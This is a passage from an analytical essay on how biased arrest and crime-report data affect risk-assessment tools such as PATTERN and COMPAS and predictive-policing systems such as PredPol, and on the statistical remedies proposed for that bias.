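Official reviews of risk tools still use recorded outcomes. The National Institute of Justice tested PATTERN against rearrest or return to federal custody, and its 2024 review gives the size of the racial differences in calibration. At the same score, each group's chance of the predicted outcome differed from White people's by this many percentage points:

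| | General scale, men | General scale, women | Violence scale, men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −6.6 | −7.9 | +4.9 |
| Hispanic | −4.3 | −4.4 | +1.3 |
| Native American | +12.5 | +11.1 | +1.4* |
| Asian | −9.3 | −9.9* | −2.1* |

(An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.)

A negative number means the tool overstates a group's risk compared with White people's. The overstatement for Black people has been growing. For Black women, it rose from 6.9 points among those released in 2018 to 7.9 among those released in 2019. According to the review, part of the change may come from shifts in how often police arrest each group, but those shifts cannot fully explain the figure for Black women, because the overstatement was already present in the data used to develop the tool.

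The review's wording is more careful than most vendors'. It says that PATTERN predicts accurately for all five groups, but it also calls the differences in the table "a form of racial bias" and the institute's "leading concern" about the tool. On the general scale, 59 per cent of Black men and 38 per cent of White men fall into the higher-risk categories. The review does not call this gap bias, since it could reflect real differences in recidivism. It acknowledges that the arrest data may be biased and that it is often difficult or impossible to tell real group differences from systemic bias, but it does not estimate how bias in the arrest data would change its results.

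A rough version of the sensitivity analysis, using the published figures, shows that label bias could either worsen the review's finding or cancel it, depending on whose reoffending the police miss. Among men PATTERN placed in the higher-risk categories on the general scale, 72 per cent of White men and 66 per cent of Black men had a new arrest or returned to custody. If police missed more of the White reoffenders in those categories, the true gap would be wider than six points, and the tool would be harsher on Black men than the review suggests. For the gap to close, about 520 of the Black men in those categories, or 3.5 per cent of all Black men in the study, would have to have reoffended without being caught, assuming none of the White men in those categories did.

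The Bureau of Prisons has considered testing PATTERN against reconvictions instead of arrests. This would hide more reoffenders, because anyone who reoffended but escaped conviction would count as a success. The Bureau had not made this change by January 2026. *Federal Prisons*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists version 1.3, from 2022, as the most recent, and that version still counts any arrest as recidivism.

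Newer evidence on race has been slow to appear. The August 2024 review is the latest PATTERN revalidation that the Bureau of Prisons lists among its First Step Act reports. It covers people who left prison before the tool came into use in January 2020, so it does not show how PATTERN performs when prisoners can earn earlier release by lowering their scores. The institute planned to examine the first such releases next, but warned that the pandemic and the unrest of summer 2020 might have changed whom police arrested. *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025), a journal article on the same tool, is not an independent check because two of the institute's consultants co-wrote it. The Justice Department's separate duty to report to Congress each year on the First Step Act expired in 2025, according to GAO, and Congress had not renewed it by March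 2026.

### Data bias under the EU AI Act

European law requires developers of some crime-prediction tools to look for bias in their data, and label bias may be the kind that matters most. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) deliberately added bias to the training data from seven datasets, including COMPAS. In some experiments they removed members of a disadvantaged group, and in others they changed some of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. Removing people led to less discrimination than researchers usually assume, while false labels could do much more harm, especially when combined with inputs that act as proxies for group membership. They could measure these effects because they tested the models against unaltered labels. For COMPAS, however, the unaltered labels were still records of recidivism, so the experiment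 shows the effect of adding label bias but not how much the data already contained.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The ban, which took effect on 2 February 2025, does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity. Police tools that also use other information to assess someone's risk of offending or reoffending are legal but count as high-risk. Their developers must use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and must examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. According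 to Ceccon and colleagues, how developers should carry out the examination is "left completely undefined". A developer could complete it by checking a rearrest model only against more arrest records, which omit people who reoffended without being arrested.

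## Missing outcomes and feedback from police deployment

Officials' earlier decisions determine which outcomes a model can learn from. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody finds out what that defendant would have done if released. Yang and Dobbie's New York data, for example, covered only men whom a judge had released. Police similarly shape data about places, because officers find drugs and weapons where they patrol, and those finds go into the next forecast.

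### When prejudice makes a score more favourable

An outcome that is recorded only after a certain decision is called a selective label. Rambachan and Roth (2020) proved in *Bias In, Bias Out? Evaluating the Folk Wisdom* that a model trained on such labels can reverse the prejudice of whoever made the decisions. Many people expect the model to copy that prejudice, as the slogan "bias in, bias out" implies.

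Their main example is police searches. Suppose officers stop 100 White and 100 Black pedestrians whose recorded details are the same. In each group, 50 people behave suspiciously and each have a 40 per cent chance of carrying contraband, while the other 50 each have a 10 per cent chance. The officers notice who is behaving suspiciously but do not record it. Because they are prejudiced, they search every Black person but search White people only if the chance of contraband is above 30 per cent.

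| | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| People carrying contraband | 25 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| Searches (finds) | 50 (20) | 100 (25) |
| Score from a model of finds, trained on searches only | 40% | 25% |
| Score from a model of whom officers search | 50% | 100% |
| Score from a model of finds that counts unsearched people as carrying nothing | 20% | 25% |

A model trained only on the searches gives White pedestrians a higher score than Black pedestrians. If police searched everyone with a score above 30 per cent, they would search all the White pedestrians and none of the Black ones. The score for White pedestrians is too high because officers searched only those who behaved suspiciously, and the model has no record of behaviour. Officers searched all the Black pedestrians, so their score is correct.

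In the general version, officers search a White person if the chance of a find is at least *c*, and a Black person if it is at least *c* − *τ*, where *τ* measures their prejudice. As *τ* rises, the model's scores for Black people fall or stay the same, and its scores for White people do not change. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. The comparison is with a model trained on fair searches, which would give both groups 40 per cent in the example. The result does not guarantee that Black people will get lower scores than White people, or that the scores will be fair.

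Prejudice can have the same effect when it leads to fewer recorded outcomes instead of more. Rambachan and Roth describe a manager who hires only exceptional Black applicants, so a model trained on data about the staff overrates Black applicants as a group. Similarly, if a judge releases most White defendants but only the safest-looking Black ones, the released Black defendants will reoffend less often than Black defendants as a whole would, and a model trained on them will understate the group's risk.

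Rambachan and Roth tested the idea on records of New York City's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, which include more than 350,000 searches. To simulate prejudice, they kept the results of only half the searches and set a lower threshold for keeping searches of Black people. They also hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the model. As the simulated prejudice grew, fewer Black people had risk scores in the top half.

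### When the reversal fails

Bias reversal requires officers to know something relevant that the data leave out. Their prejudice must also take the form of a lower threshold for searching one group; if they instead misjudge that group's behaviour, the result may not hold. Finally, the model must be able to use race or infer it from other inputs. Otherwise, it would give everyone in the example a 30 per cent chance of a find, based on 45 finds in 150 searches. If other inputs reveal race only partly, more prejudice can move the racial gap in either direction.

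The choice of label can also introduce racial bias. A model that predicts whom officers will search copies their prejudice directly. So does a model that treats everyone they did not search as carrying nothing, as the last row of the table shows.

Tools that predict rearrest combine both kinds of selection. Developers usually leave detained defendants out of the data, which can reverse a judge's bias. But they count released defendants who reoffend without being caught as not having reoffended, just as the last row counts unsearched people as carrying nothing, and this brings police bias into the label. Rambachan and Roth refute "bias in, bias out" as a general rule, but their main result assumes that the label is accurate, so it does not show that tools trained on arrests are free of bias.

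### Drug patrols in Oakland

Forecasts of where crime will occur add another problem, because police act on a forecast and then record what they find. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) simulated this process in Oakland, California. It combined an artificial population that matched the city's with a national drug survey to estimate how many people in each area used drugs. The estimated rate of use was fairly even across the city, but two clusters of mostly non-White, low-income neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

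Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of White people, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. This shows only that the forecasts reproduced a pattern in the records. To test whether patrols would strengthen that pattern, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed the extra crimes into later forecasts. The algorithm then predicted a growing share of crime in the areas it had already targeted.

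The 20 per cent figure is an assumption. PredPol also objected that its product uses neither drug offences nor arrests (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021, *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*). In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports, and that the article had simplified its description of them. This answers the objection about arrests but not the one about drug offences, which still matters because police learn of most burglaries from victims but have to discover most drug crimes themselves.

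### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains how such a loop develops with a simple model based on an urn. The urn contains red balls for the crimes on record in area A and black balls for those in area B. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If she discovers a crime there, she adds another ball of the same colour.

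If the two areas have the same crime rate, each should get half of the patrols. In the model, however, the long-run split is random, and its probabilities depend on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely.

If the crime rates differ at all, the area with more crime eventually gets every patrol. This happens even if the chance of discovering a crime is 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B. The records grow like two savings accounts paying 10 and 11 per cent interest, where the second eventually holds nearly all the money.

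This can take a very long time. If both areas start with equal records and luck plays no part, A's record has to grow about a thousandfold before B gets twice as many patrols. It happens faster when the difference between the areas is larger. In the two parts of Oakland with the most drug records, estimated drug use would justify sending 57 per cent of patrols to the busier part. In a simulation where old records gradually dropped out, that part was getting all the patrols by the end of 1,000 days.

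Residents' reports weaken the loop because they arrive wherever the officer happens to be. Suppose residents report crime at its true rate, and reported and discovered crimes count equally. Area A's share of patrols, *x*, then settles where

*x* = *λ*ₐ(1 + *x*) / [*λ*ₐ(1 + *x*) + *λ*ᵦ(2 − *x*)]

Here *λ*ₐ and *λ*ᵦ are the crime rates in A and B. The 1 in (1 + *x*) stands for A's reported crimes, which arrive every day, and the *x* for its discovered crimes, which the officer adds only on days when she is there. These are the shares of patrols that would go to the area with more crime:

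| Crime rates | Correct share | Discovered crimes only | Discovered and reported crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% and 10% | 52% | 100% | 54% |
| 20% and 10% | 67% | 100% | 73% |
| Oakland's two busiest areas | 57% | 100% | 60% |

Ensign and colleagues emphasise that reports cannot remove the distortion completely, but under these assumptions the reports remove most of it. In simulations of PredPol itself, however, the forecasts still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes.

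Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that leaves the software unchanged. If officers spend 90 per cent of their days in A and 10 per cent in B, the department discards 90 per cent of the crimes they discover in A and 10 per cent of those they discover in B. If A and B have the same crime rate *λ*, A then adds 0.9 × *λ* × 0.1 to the records and B adds the same amount, 0.1 × *λ* × 0.9. The department does not discard residents' reports. With this correction, PredPol's simulated forecasts varied around the correct shares.

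The correction allows for how often officers visit an area, but not for what they do there. If they search everyone they meet in A and nobody in B, A will still appear to have more crime. Ensign and colleagues assume that discoveries and reports both follow the true crime rate, and they acknowledge that their solution might not work otherwise.

### The Los Angeles field trial

Neither simulation allows for the possibility that patrols prevent crime, which is the reason police use forecasts. Evidence from real patrols comes from a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol in their spare time. An algorithm of the PredPol type had chosen the boxes on some days and a police analyst on others, at random, and the officers did not know which. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018),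 in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared the arrests on the two kinds of day. Their counts of Black, Latino and White people, adjusted for an unequal number of days in one division, add up as follows:

| | Analyst's map | Algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests in the three divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black share of those arrests | 41% | 41% |
| Arrests inside the boxes | 169 | 326 |
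| Black share of arrests inside the boxes | 49% | 56% |

The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, but the algorithm had also picked boxes with more crime. The ratio of arrests to reported crimes was about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9 to 8.5 per cent in the third.

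The trial could have detected a large change in whom the police arrested across a division. It was much less able to detect a change inside the boxes, which accounted for only 3 per cent of arrests on analyst days and 6 per cent on algorithm days. Black people made up 49 per cent of arrests inside the boxes on analyst days and 56 per cent on algorithm days. That difference could easily be chance, but the trial does not rule out a real increase of that size. The number of arrests of Black people inside the boxes rose from 82 to 182.

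The comparison would not reveal any bias that the algorithm shared with the analysts. Brantingham and colleagues say that their results do not show whether the arrests themselves were biased, and they had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. The design was also a poor test for feedback. Each division switched at random between analyst and algorithm days, so crimes that officers discovered on one kind of day could influence the maps for both.

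There may have been little feedback to find, though, because the algorithm forecast only burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which police mostly learn about from victims. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a later experiment in Pittsburgh, limited feedback by forecasting serious violence, since reports of it depend less on whether police are nearby. Officers there made only four arrests in 20,000 hot-spot patrols, according to Akpinar and colleagues, so they discovered little that could have distorted later forecasts.

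### Longer use in Baltimore

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* criticises the Los Angeles trial for not examining where police end up after long use of a forecast. The paper's simulation of Baltimore compares a PredPol-type model with ordinary hot-spot maps, which mark where recent crimes cluster. The eight scenarios vary the number of officers, whether residents report crimes, and whether the data include all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

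The PredPol-type model was the most accurate method in seven of the eight scenarios. It also distributed police most evenly between Black and White neighbourhoods in five scenarios, or six after allowing for the amount of crime. But its patrols became more unevenly distributed across neighbourhoods over time in all eight scenarios, while patrols based on a hot-spot map with a longer crime history did so in three. Returning to hot-spot maps would therefore not eliminate feedback, though the problem might grow more slowly.

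Patrols shifted towards White neighbourhoods when the PredPol-type model was trained on all crimes, but towards Black neighbourhoods when it was trained only on aggravated assaults. The simulation assumes that recorded crimes are all the crimes in the city, that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere, and that patrols do not prevent any crime.

### Whether victims' reports avoid the problem

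Companies that sell crime forecasts often point out that they rely on reports from victims. Victims and witnesses make around 80 per cent of crime reports and police at the scene about 6 per cent, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). Using only reports from the public reduces feedback from patrols, but it introduces another bias if people in some areas call the police less often.

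Akpinar and colleagues simulated this in Bogotá, Colombia, using a 2014 survey that asked residents of each district whether they had been victims of a crime and had reported it. Reporting rates ranged from 13 to 33 per cent. Usaquén had the highest share of victims, 18 per cent of residents in half a year, but only 13 per cent of those victims told the police, or 2.3 reports per 100 residents. In Kennedy, 13 per cent of residents were victims and 28 per cent of those reported it, or 3.6 reports per 100 residents. Kennedy therefore looks more dangerous than Usaquén in police data, although its residents were less likely to be victims.

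The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes that matched the survey, then trained a PredPol-type model to pick the 50 square kilometres with the most crime each day. When the model had data on every crime, it assigned about the right number of hot spots to each district. With reported crimes only, it predicted 20 per cent of the true number of hot spots in Usaquén and 126 per cent in Kennedy. On average, an area in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to count as a hot spot. A simple moving average of past crimes produced similar errors.

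The simulation had no patrols, so none of this involved feedback. Its conditions were also unusually good for the model, because the artificial crimes followed the same kind of pattern that the model assumed.

Dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate helped only partly. Suppose two blocks each have ten crimes and residents report one in five overall, but by chance all four reports come from the first block. Dividing by the reporting rate gives 20 crimes in the first block and none in the second. The total is right, but police would still neglect the second block. A full correction would need a separate survey for each small area.

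In the United States, it is hard to predict which racial groups would be affected by errors from uneven crime reporting. Akpinar and colleagues describe a study in which victims reported 44 per cent of assaults by Black offenders on Black victims, compared with 25 to 33 per cent for other combinations of race. That could lead a model to overestimate assaults in Black neighbourhoods relative to others. Poverty does not have a consistent effect on reporting either. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) describes research in which people in poorer neighbourhoods were less willing to report crime, but a later analysis found this only among men.

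Officers may also ignore a forecast that adjusts for unreported crime. *Selection Neglect in Policing Decisions* reports an experiment in which participants earn money for patrolling whichever of two neighbourhoods has more crime, including unreported crime. Police officers who did a task of this kind were 36 percentage points less accurate when they had to adjust for reporting rates. An algorithm that made the adjustment did not improve their predictions, because officers who neglected reporting rates overrode its advice.

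### The University of Chicago model

In 2022 a team at the University of Chicago led by Ishanu Chattopadhyay published a model that forecasts crime and can also be used to examine the police. It divides a city into tiles about 1,000 feet across and records when violent and property crimes occur in each. It then looks for pairs of tiles where past crimes in one help predict later crimes in the other, and combines these links into a forecast. It can link distant tiles, such as those that share a train line, because unlike PredPol's algorithm it does not assume that crime spreads mainly to nearby places.

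The model predicts crime a week ahead "with about 90% accuracy", according to the University of Chicago's *Algorithm predicts crime a week in advance, but reveals bias*. The 90% figure is an average AUC, not the share of forecasts that were right, and a forecast counted as correct if the crime came within a day of the predicted date. The share of correct forecasts would be a poor measure of the model because fewer than one Chicago tile in ten has a violent crime on a given day, so always forecasting no violent crime would be right more than 90% of the time.

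The researchers calculated the AUC separately for each tile, so it measures how well the model distinguishes days with crime from days without crime in the same place. It does not measure whether the model compares neighbourhoods correctly. If residents of one tile report half as many crimes as residents of another, the model could score equally well in both and still make the first look safer.

The team left out drug offences and traffic stops, whose records depend more on police discretion, but did not claim that this made the data unbiased. Chattopadhyay said that algorithms "might not be biased, but the input may be", according to *Researchers use AI to predict crime, biased policing in major U.S. cities* (Jany, 2022). He also said that police should not use the forecasts to flood neighbourhoods with officers.

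He proposed using the model to audit the police instead. When the team simulated a rise in crime across Chicago, predicted arrests rose in wealthier neighbourhoods and fell in poorer ones. The University of Chicago interprets this as a sign that wealthier areas draw police away from poorer ones when crime increases. The city's records showed a similar difference when crime rose between winter and summer.

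If that interpretation is right, the bias leaves poorer neighbourhoods under-protected rather than over-policed. But the team had no data on where officers were, so it could not confirm that they moved. Arrests might also fall because witnesses are less willing to cooperate or the crimes are harder to solve. The audit compares neighbourhoods by wealth, which is correlated with race in American cities but is not a substitute for it.

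*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) audits crime records by comparing areas with similar patterns of recorded crime and flagging any where reporting differs from the rest. This can show a city where to investigate, but the paper warns that an unusual reporting pattern does not show how much crime is missing from the records or why.

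## Whether a bias-free predictor can be built from biased records

Many critics of crime prediction conclude from the gaps in police records that no one can show a model to be free of racial bias. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A model learns to predict its label.
2. The label depends on enforcement as well as on conduct.
3. Enforcement differs by race.
4. The records alone do not reveal by how much.
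5. Therefore nobody can show that the model treats people who behave alike equally.

If the argument is right, no evidence exists to support a vendor's claim that its tool has no racial bias. A model could still treat people equally if a bias in its inputs happened to cancel a bias in its label.

### Testing the premises

The first premise holds for most models with enough data, although missing outcomes can make a model reverse officials' prejudice instead of copying it. Learning the label does little harm if the label's errors are even. Suppose police catch one in four reoffenders, whoever they are. Then

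P(rearrest | inputs) = ¼ × P(reoffence | inputs)

Scores that are all a quarter of what they should be still rank people correctly and treat equal conduct equally. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) prove that giving a model more inputs does not worsen its predictions of the true outcome if the label differs from that outcome only by random error unrelated to the inputs. Racial bias arises when the errors are related to race or to anything that correlates with it.

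Defenders of risk tools usually dispute the second premise. Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp, whom Mayson cites, regard arrests for violence as a valid measure, unaffected by racial differences in policing. The national figures for robbery partly support this view, but police in some cities make arrests in a much smaller share of assaults than police in others.

Predicting violence has its own difficulties, because someone has to decide what counts as violent and because violent arrests are fairly rare. Mayson asks whether burglary, a bar fight or drunk driving would count. In *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, Berk and Elzarka (2019) analysed 300,000 people who appeared before a magistrate in a large American metropolitan area between 2007 and 2015. After release, 10 per cent were arrested for violence and 33 per cent were arrested for something else.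 Pennsylvania's sentencing commission concluded in 2018 that it could not predict violence accurately enough to give judges the scores.

The police play little part in recording missed court dates, because the court itself knows who was due to appear and whether they came. But Mayson notes that jurisdictions define a failure to appear differently, and a judge who overlooks one defendant's late arrival might issue a warrant for another's. A forecast of who will turn up in court is also little help in identifying who is dangerous.

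Biased inputs can distort predictions even when the label is accurate. Mayson once worked as a public defender in New Orleans, where police arrested Black men so often for trivial things that three past arrests revealed almost nothing about a Black man, while three arrests on a White man's record signalled highly unusual behaviour. A tool that ignores race gives both men the same score, so it overstates the Black man's risk relative to the White man's. If the label were accurate, a developer could fix this by letting the tool weigh arrests differently by race, but most developers avoid doing so. Pennsylvania's commission replaced past arrests with convictions as an input, which made its tool less accurate.

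The third premise is true of some crimes in some places. The evidence of unequal enforcement is strong for marijuana and speeding and weak for robbery. Mayson also cites US Justice Department investigations in Ferguson, Baltimore and New Orleans, which found racial disparities in arrests that crime rates alone could not explain. The argument can hold even if the premise is not true everywhere. A developer who trains a tool on one county's arrests has to show that enforcement was equal in that county, and cannot do so with a national average.

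The fourth premise is correct, but the conclusion does not quite follow from it. Sensitivity analysis of the records can show how much hidden reoffending would change an audit's result, but not how much hidden reoffending there is. Evidence from outside the records can sometimes supply that information, as phone data did for speeding. To reach the conclusion, a sceptic would have to show that no outside evidence could ever be good enough.

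The argument therefore succeeds against tools that predict arrest for any offense, as most do, according to Mayson. It is weaker against a tool that predicts robbery, and weaker still against one that predicts missed court dates.

### Changing the label

The most direct remedy is to train the model on something closer to the outcome that matters, and this has worked in health care. Many American health systems use a commercial tool to select patients with complex needs for extra care. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* that the tool was less likely to select Black patients than equally ill White patients. It was trained to predict future medical spending, which was lower for Black patients because they had less access to care. According to Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, Obermeyer's team showed that predicting medical need more directly would be more accurate and fairer.

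The researchers could do this because they had data on illness as well as spending, but their measure of illness was probably imperfect. One version counts patients whom doctors find to have at least three chronic diseases in the following year, so it would miss people who are ill but never see a doctor.

Courts have no comparable second measure of crime. Convictions are a poor substitute because, as Berk and Elzarka point out, about 90 per cent of cases end in a plea bargain, and the offence in the bargain often has little to do with what the person did. They also see no reason to assume that race doesn't affect the bargaining.

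Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample when collecting it for everyone would cost too much. For crime, that might mean a confidential survey of people released before trial. Nobody could check whether they answered honestly, or whether people of different races were equally honest.

### Dropping inputs

If a developer cannot change the label, removing an input can help. More information generally improves a model's predictions of the label, but it can worsen its predictions of the true outcome.

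Take two groups of men, equal in number, who all have two prior arrests. One group lives in a heavily policed area and the other in a lightly policed one:

| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Share of crimes that lead to an arrest | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Past crimes behind two arrests | 4 | 8 |
| Chance of reoffending | 40% | 60% |
| Chance of rearrest, and score if the tool uses the area | 20% | 15% |
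| Score if the tool ignores the area | 17.5% | 17.5% |

The men in the heavily policed area have committed fewer crimes and are less likely to commit another, but they are more likely to be rearrested. A tool that uses area as an input therefore ranks the two groups in the wrong order. Removing that input reduces the average squared difference between the scores and the true chance of reoffending from 0.121 to 0.116.

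Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general rule. Write *Y* for the true outcome, *Y*′ for the label, *Z* for the input in question and *X* for the other inputs. Dropping *Z* improves predictions of *Y*, or at least does not worsen them, if

Cov(*Y*, *Z* | *X*) and Cov(*Y*′, *Z* | *X*) have opposite signs.

In words, among people who are otherwise alike, a higher value of the input is associated with a higher value of the label but a lower value of the true outcome, or the reverse. The rule requires the score to change linearly with *Z*, which is always true of a yes-or-no input such as living in a heavily policed area.

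A developer can calculate the second covariance from arrest records but not the first, which depends on unrecorded crimes. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrated this with 25,918 felony arrests of Black and White people in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. One model predicted rearrest from age and past arrests, and another also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Because nobody had recorded who really reoffended, the researchers kept the arrest data the same and simulated reoffending under different assumptions. The smaller model did better if people from heavily policed districts offended less than others of the same age and record, while the larger model did better if they offended sufficiently more.

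Dropping inputs helped in health care, where predictions could be checked against patients' needs. Two models predicted spending from a synthetic copy of Obermeyer's data, one using 150 inputs and the other using the 128 that remained after past spending and demographic details were removed. At every size, a programme using the smaller model enrolled more patients with high needs and more Black patients.

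Even when dropping an input is the right decision, the tool may still be unfair. In the table, the tool that doesn't use area gives all the men the same score, although those in the lightly policed area are much more dangerous. To score them correctly, the tool would have to subtract points for living in the heavily policed area, and it could learn this only from data on reoffending.

The same problem limits Mayson's suggestion of letting a tool weight arrests differently by race. If the New Orleans tool predicted rearrest, it might learn that Black men with three arrests are likely to have a fourth, and raise their scores.

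### Adjusting inputs for race

Other remedies keep the inputs but try to remove the racial differences in them. Berk and Elzarka, like Yang and Dobbie, fit a model only on White people and use it to score everyone, but they make further adjustments because Black people tend to have different records. They aim for a tool that enough stakeholders will accept, whether or not the complaints about bias are correct. Their method has the same weakness as Yang and Dobbie's if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct.

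The economists David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull developed a different adjustment and applied it to bail decisions in New York City. They compare the inputs of Black and White defendants who would have the same outcome if released, then remove the average difference. Suppose that, among men who would stay out of trouble if released, Black men have an average of three prior arrests and White men have one. The adjustment subtracts two arrests from every Black man's total before the model uses it, so Black and White men who would stay out of trouble get the same average score.

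This comparison also requires outcomes for detained defendants. Courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges release many more people than others, so the economists can estimate what would have happened if everyone had been released. This deals with the selective labels but not with unequal enforcement, because the estimates still rely on recorded misconduct.

If a fifth of the White men with no recorded misconduct had reoffended unnoticed, and that fifth averaged 3.5 prior arrests, the White average would be 1.5 instead of 1. The adjustment would then subtract only 1.5 arrests from each Black man's total, which is too few.

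### Imposing a fairness constraint

A developer can also require the model to satisfy a fairness metric. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) proved that this can make predictions more accurate when the labels are biased, although people usually expect it to make them less accurate. They mainly had hiring and lending in mind, but the mathematics also applies to policing.

Suppose a court scores 200 people in group 1 and 100 in group 2. Half of each group have an earlier conviction. In both groups, 80 per cent of people with an earlier conviction reoffend, as do 20 per cent of those without one. Police arrest every reoffender in group 1 but only a random half of those in group 2. The best tool would label everyone with an earlier conviction high risk.

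A developer who looks for the most accurate tool will not find that one. In group 2, only 40 per cent of people with a conviction have a new arrest, so the tool makes the fewest recorded mistakes by labelling everyone in the group low risk. Its false negative rate is then 20 per cent in group 1 and 100 per cent in group 2. Requiring equal false negative rates, which Blum and Stangl call equal opportunity, leads to the best tool:

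| | No constraint | Equal false negative rates |
|---|---|---|
| People labelled high risk in group 1 | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| People labelled high risk in group 2 | 0 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Mistakes, counting new arrests | 65 | 75 |
| Mistakes, counting new crimes | 90 | 60 |

The constraint removes thirty mistakes, although it appears to add ten. It works because police miss reoffenders at random, so the reoffenders they catch in group 2 are a representative sample of all reoffenders in that group. The best tool therefore has a false negative rate of 20 per cent in both groups, even when the developer calculates it from arrests.

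Write *r* for group 2's share of all defendants, *η* for the share of people the best tool gets wrong, and *ν* for the share of group 2's reoffenders whom police miss. In this case the constraint finds the best tool if

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*η*) + *r*[(1 − *η*)(1 − 2*ν*) − *η*] > 0

With *r* = 1/3, *η* = 0.2 and *ν* = 0.5, the left side is 0.33. If group 2 made up four-fifths of defendants, the left side would be −0.04, and the most accurate tool with equal false negative rates would label nobody high risk. The group with good records has to be large enough to prevent this.

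Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, showed that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient in the original setting, and extended the result to other kinds of data and bias. But the result still requires that the best tool satisfy the fairness constraint on the true data, and Blum and Stangl assume that the groups have equal true base rates.

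Arrest records can't show whether the two groups reoffend at the same rate. The records would be identical if police missed half the reoffenders in group 2, or if they caught all of them and its members reoffended half as often as group 1's. In the second case, the fairness constraint would add ten real mistakes. Equal base rates are plausible for marijuana use but not for robbery.

The fairness constraint also has to suit the type of bias. In the example, the best tool has a recorded false positive rate of 20 per cent in group 1 and 40 per cent in group 2, because it correctly labels hidden reoffenders high risk and these labels count as mistakes in the records. A developer who required both error rates to be equal across the groups would reject it. Requiring demographic parity would lead the developer to the best tool here, but Blum and Stangl show that this constraint fails when reoffenders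 are missing from the data instead of mislabelled.

Mayson objects to all such adjustments unless someone knows how distorted the records are, which is very rare. Without that knowledge, Mayson argues, the developer is changing the scores to match a preferred picture of crime that may be no more accurate than the original.

### Fairness and accuracy in Broward County

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Ignacio Cofone and Warut Khern-am-nuai claim that COMPAS gives Black people scores 12 to 19 per cent higher than other people's, all else equal, and that making such scores fairer need not make them less accurate.

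The racial gap was estimated in three ways. Weighting gives more influence to people whose characteristics are rare in their group, so that the two groups have similar characteristics overall. Matching compares each Black person with a similar person of another race. A causal forest divides people into many small sets with similar characteristics and compares scores by race within each set.

All three can remove the influence of a characteristic only if the data include it. The article says that the estimates control for criminal history and socioeconomic status, but it lists only age, sex, marital status, language, legal and custody status, and details of the assessment as variables, with no measure of prior arrests, prior convictions, income or employment. Black defendants in Broward County were more likely to have prior arrests, which raise a COMPAS score, so differences in criminal records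 may explain the gap. ProPublica's regression did control for criminal history, so it is better evidence on this point.

It is also unclear what the 12 to 19 per cent measures, because the article describes it once as a difference in scores and once as a difference in recidivism rates. The file's 60,789 rows cover only about 20,000 assessments, because each assessment has separate rows for its recidivism, violence and failure-to-appear scores.

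ProPublica's file cannot be the training dataset of COMPAS, although Cofone and Khern-am-nuai call it that, because it contains scores that COMPAS gave people in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. The tool's developers had already published an evaluation of it in 2009. Analyzing the file can show what COMPAS produced but not what was wrong with the data used to build it.

The mistake undermines the article's claim that COMPAS makes the bias in its data worse. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained their own model to predict who in the file had a high COMPAS score. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high score in the file, and 2.66 times as likely to be predicted to have one. They conclude that about a fifth of the bias comes from their model, and that COMPAS probably adds at least as much to the bias in its own data.

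The new model was imitating COMPAS, not learning from arrests. Models that make yes-or-no predictions can easily exaggerate a gap. If 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another have high scores, and a model has only group membership to go on, it is most accurate when it predicts a high score for everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. Any tool that turns probabilities into labels carries this risk, but the gap in the new model's predictions is not a measurement of COMPAS.

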